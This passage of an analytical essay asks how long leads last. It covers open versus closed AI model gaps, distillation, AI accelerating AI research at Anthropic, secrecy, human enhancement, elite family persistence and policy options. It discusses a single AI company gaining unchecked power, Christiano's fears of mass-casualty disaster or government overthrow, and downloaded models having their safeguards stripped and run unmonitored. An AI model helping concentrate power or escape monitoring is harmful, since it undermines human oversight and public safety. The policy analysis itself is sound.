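Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that American firms now catch up more slowly than they used to. In their model, two firms in each industry compete to innovate, and the follower can sometimes catch up by copying the leader's technology. They fitted the model to US data and tested several explanations for why markups and profits have risen and the number of new firms has fallen since about 1980. The best explanation was that followers had become less able to copy leaders, which means a lower d.

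Akcigit and Ates also found that the 1 per cent of firms with the most patents received about 35 per cent of new patents in the early 1980s and about half by the 2010s. Leaders may use those patents to block imitators. The evidence for slower copying is indirect, though, because nobody observed the copying itself, and researchers using a different model might attribute the same trends to another cause.

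### How far behind AI's followers are

AI developers catch up much faster than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell but don't share. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a company had first sold a closed model that scored at least as well on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

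Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills and found a lag of about four months on individual tasks and seven on simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different collection of hacking tests.

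The last column below converts each lag into a rough value of d, using the 1/d rule.

| Comparison | Lag | Implied d, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best open model, many tests (Raschka) | 93 days | 3.9 |
| Best American open model, many tests (Raschka) | 177 days | 2.1 |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 2.7 |
| Hacking (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 1.7 to 2.0 |

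These values are probably too high. Raschka points out that companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the true lag could be longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns that every test belongs to a particular era, and that using one set of tests to compare models over several years is a mistake.

Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Large companies and governments can therefore catch up sooner than a small business that wants to keep its data on its own machines.

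The gap between open and closed AI models can also widen. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the average difference in test scores fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to nearly zero in February 2025. It then grew to 3.3 points as the leading companies improved at reasoning.

Followers catch up partly by distillation, training their own models on the answers a leader's models give. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling improperly. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) ("Over 60 per cent of the AI models companies use became 'Chinese-made' in a year and a half"). Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an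 open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies signed it within days.

Anthropic has a safeguard against distillation and won't publish how it works. The software engineer Addy Osmani thinks this secrecy is fair but complains that users can get more cautious treatment without being told. The surest protection would be to stop selling access to the model, which would leave rivals no answers to train on but would also end the revenue that pays for the company's research.

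### Cheaper models and an eight-day lead

Prices also show how quickly an advantage fades. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after that. The cost falls fastest at first, by 66 per cent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

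The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that AI companies' investors may be subsidising customers, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is.

A leader can keep its lead even as prices fall. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' own models are getting cheaper too, so open models threaten them less than it appears.

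The leading companies are also very close to one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave it a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests. The previous record was 169. Epoch AI had found that the record was rising by 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equalled about four months of progress.

Fable 5.2's lead lasted eight days. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and an Epoch AI report that day found the two models roughly tied. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says OpenAI put its model 5.5 points ahead on one test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. The comparison wasn't quite even, because OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks and Anthropic's covered only 113.

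OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days. It must have been building its own model for months, so the two companies were probably close all along and the apparent lead came mostly from their release dates. A rival with its own research can also overtake the leader, which the equation leaves out. On a different index, Fable 5.2 had itself just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

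### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in AI could reinforce itself if a better model helped its owner build the next one sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

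If Claude instantly finished the 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such estimates, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk.

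Four staff members from the research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed directly, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and says METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

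These figures allow a crude estimate of r. If the old pace was 14 points a year and AI has doubled it, AI adds another 14 points a year. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose by roughly 20 points between October 2025 and November 2026. Each point of capability would then add about 0.7 points a year to the pace, so r is about 0.7. With METR's range, r could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4.

All of these values are below the estimates of d in the table, although 1.4 isn't far below the lowest. With r at 0.7, the lead would start to run away only if followers were more than 17 months behind (1/0.7 years). With r at 1.4, about nine months would be enough. The estimate also exaggerates the leader's advantage, because rivals can buy its public models and use them in their own research, so only the models it keeps private speed up its work without speeding up theirs.

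But r could rise. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research and requires k times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and k is 1.5, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If k is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows.

People who doubt that progress will explode often point out that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips went through about twenty doublings over that period, so each one needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. That puts k for chips at about 1.15, well under 2, but nobody knows the figure for AI.

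A better reason for doubt is that cleverer researchers may still have to wait for experiments. Testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which needs expensive chips for days or weeks. If experiments take up half of research time, even instant thinking would only double the speed of research. Doubling AI's ability might then add very little, even if good ideas were plentiful.

Faster progress also needn't put one company permanently ahead. If a follower is three months behind and gets the same feedback from its own AI, it will reach each stage three months later. The gap in capability may still become much larger, since three months of progress is 3.5 points at a rate of 14 points a year and 7 points at a rate of 28. As in Bostrom's example of the two projects, the danger depends on what the leader could do during those months.

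People have become more alarmed about this. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who argued in 2014 that governments would probably overpower an AI team that suddenly succeeded. He now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Sceptics reply that METR's report leaves out too much to support conclusions like these.

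### Leads that outsiders can't see

It omits the most important evidence, which Anthropic redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces an explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap", which would make the risks worse. Both are reasons to keep d low.

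Secrecy also makes d hard to measure. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have private models more powerful than their public ones, and that the acceleration is visible only when these are counted. The eight-day gap between Fable 5.2 and its rival is therefore weak evidence of which company was ahead internally. A leader might also choose to hide its lead, as the British did while they were reading German messages.

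The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, invented the obstetric forceps around 1600 and kept them secret for more than a century. They reportedly carried the instrument in a covered box and blindfolded the mother. The secret brought them rich and royal patients, but one family could attend only a limited number of births, and it never controlled the profession. An AI company can run many copies of a secret model, so secrecy limits its reach much less.

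### When each generation overtakes the last

An enhanced person could lose their lead to younger people with better enhancements. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, compares enhancement to buying a phone, because a better one comes out soon after you buy it. People can switch to a new drug, but they can't replace the embryo they grew from, and a brain implant may work well only if a surgeon fits it in early childhood, while the brain is still learning to use it.

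If such enhancements improved as fast as electronics, each group of children would soon face younger and more capable competitors. People are now at their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years. Sparrow thinks this period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would keep falling behind for the rest of their lives. Sparrow concludes that preferring a ban on some enhancements might be rational.

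The argument depends on how fast the technology improves. Progress would have to be much faster than in psychiatry, where big improvements take decades, but not so fast that all predictions fail. Embryo selection isn't yet improving at close to that pace. Even if Nucleus's claims are right, seven years of progress added only about 3 IQ points to the gain from choosing among five embryos, while ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points.

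Older people can also keep power after younger ones overtake them in ability. Reasoning speed peaks in early adulthood, yet the typical head of a large American company is in their late fifties and has had time to gain experience, money and allies. An enhanced generation that was ahead for only three years could use that time to get the best jobs, then rely on seniority to keep them. Sparrow therefore expects people to compete furiously during those years.

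Sparrow's argument is stronger against a lasting lead for individuals than against one for families. Parents with an obsolete enhancement could still buy the newest one for their children. Without repeated purchases, the genetic advantage would fade quickly, because each child gets only half of a parent's genes. If someone with a seven-point gain has children with an unenhanced partner, the expected gain is 3.5 points for the children and 1.75 for the grandchildren. Silver's GenRich avoid this by marrying one another and enhancing every generation.

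### How long elite families stay on top

Families have kept other advantages for centuries. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared taxpayers in Florence in 1427 with people who had the same surnames in 2011. In 2011, people whose surnames had ranked near the top for earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more than people whose surnames had ranked near the bottom. The difference is small, but by ordinary estimates of social mobility it should have disappeared centuries ago.

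The economic historian Gregory Clark used surnames to estimate that families keep about 75 per cent of their advantage in status from one generation to the next. At that rate, the advantage would halve in about 70 years. Comparisons of parents' and children's incomes usually give a figure below 50 per cent. Critics of Clark say that surnames also reflect ethnic group and region, so part of the lasting advantage may belong to a whole community rather than to individual families.

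Even a revolution may not remove such an advantage. Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied China, where the Communists took the old elite's land and later kept many of their children out of secondary school and university. The old elite's grandchildren nevertheless earn about 16 per cent more than other people. The families probably passed on something other than wealth, such as attitudes to work and education.

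This supports the idea that superior ability or knowledge can outlast the loss of property, but it is much weaker evidence for lasting control. The descendants of Florence's rich families are a little better off than their neighbours, but they don't govern the city or act together. If inherited enhancements worked the same way, they would more easily keep a family's descendants comfortable than keep them in power.

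### When the weaker side combines

Less able people can also resist. In a 1993 paper and the book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why many small societies have no powerful chiefs although some members are plainly stronger or cleverer than others. From accounts of 48 such societies, he concluded that the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

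Groups usually start gently when they resist a bully. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, neighbours tell a successful hunter that his kill is a miserable bag of bones, so that he doesn't start to feel important. If mockery fails, people ignore the bully's orders, move away or expel him. In extreme cases they kill him. Weapons make this easier, because even a weak man can spear a strong one who is asleep.

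The societies Boehm describes are small, and everyone can see what everyone else does. People also own little that a bully could seize, and they can usually leave. Hereditary nobles owned slaves on the north-west coast of North America, where people caught salmon in huge numbers and stored them for the winter. A would-be ruler seems harder to restrain once they can control a store of wealth and live on it.

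Bostrom and Roache doubt that a coalition against enhanced people would be necessary. They expect a continuum of enhancement, with no obvious line between rulers and ruled. They add that societies already contain groups that could fight but often don't, such as short and tall people, or men and women. The second example fits their argument poorly, because men in most countries kept women from voting until the 20th century, even though men and women lived in the same families.

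A continuum could also make resistance harder, because people in the middle might side with those above them in the hope of joining them. Enhanced people need to form a bloc only if no single actor is strong enough alone. The reply about groups of people doesn't apply if that actor is a company with an exceptional AI system.

Coalitions can fail even when their members are much stronger together. Suppose it takes seven out of ten firms to stop a leader. Each firm would benefit if the leader failed but would rather leave the work to the others. The leader can also block the coalition by paying just four firms to stay out. A leader that was better at judging what each firm wanted could do this cheaply, much as the Spaniards gained from divisions they hadn't created.

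The weaker side also needs to know that it is losing and to have something it can withhold. The oil producers of 1872 met both conditions, because the contracts became public and the refiners couldn't work without crude oil. In Project Deal, people whose AI agents got them worse deals didn't notice. Workers can threaten to strike, but that threat will be weaker if AI can do their jobs. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them, and that this need could gradually disappear.

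### Ways of spreading access

Governments can shorten a lead by reducing r or raising d. Competition law can do either, but it usually acts after a firm has become powerful. Several other policies would spread the capability itself.

| Policy | Likely effect on r | Likely effect on d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidise use of the leader's product | may rise, since the leader earns more | rises if the product is close to the best |
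| Subsidise rivals' computing power | little change | rises |
| Make the leader license its inventions | may fall, since research pays less | rises if licensees can enter the market |
| Let anyone download the model | falls, since rivals get the same help with research | probably rises most |

Subsidies for enhancement would be expensive to maintain. Sparrow argues that free access to one enhancement would not help for long, because it would soon be obsolete and the state would have to update the whole population every few years. Embryo screening at $50,000 for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost $180 billion, excluding IVF, and would not help people already born.

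Drug regulations have the opposite effect. Bostrom and Roache explain that regulators approve drugs for treating diseases, so a company would struggle to get approval for one that only helps healthy people think better. Companies therefore have little reason to develop such drugs. Approving safe enhancers for healthy adults would raise d at little public expense.

For AI, subsidies could pay for chips. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a letter in which Huang asks governments to give start-ups more access to computing power and to invest in shared equipment for training models, which would help rivals directly. Buying everyone a subscription to the best model would give its developer more money for research, so it could raise r as well as d.

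Good evidence on compulsory licensing comes from 1956, when the US government made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that inventions building on those patents increased by 17 per cent over the next five years, mostly thanks to small, young companies. But there was no increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T kept its monopoly and bought from its own subsidiary, so other firms could use the technology but still had no way to reach customers.

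Releasing a model for download goes further than licensing, because the developer can't withdraw it later. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. As open models catch up faster, defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Open models can help defenders too. @IT describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked leading closed models for help during a cyberattack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. This example doesn't settle whether wide release is safer overall, because one attacker with a good model can threaten many organisations that have no one to run their defences.

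Wide release may also become less common. According to @IT, Meta has moved from open models to closed ones, Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model, and developers are taking longer to release weights after announcing a model. A leading model costs a lot to develop, and giving it away brings in little money unless it helps sell other products, such as chips or cloud computing. If the strongest followers stopped sharing, d would fall for everyone who relies on their models.

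Governments could slow the leaders down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development in September 2026 but disagreed about how to do it. A limit on the most capable models would let followers catch up. Expensive safety rules for every developer might make catching up harder, because the leaders could more easily afford to comply.

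As a compromise, a developer could first give a dangerous model to people who protect important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and release it more widely once they had fixed the worst flaws. The delay would also give the developer several months alone with the full model. This head start matters little if r is near the bottom of METR's range, but much more if AI research is about to speed up again.
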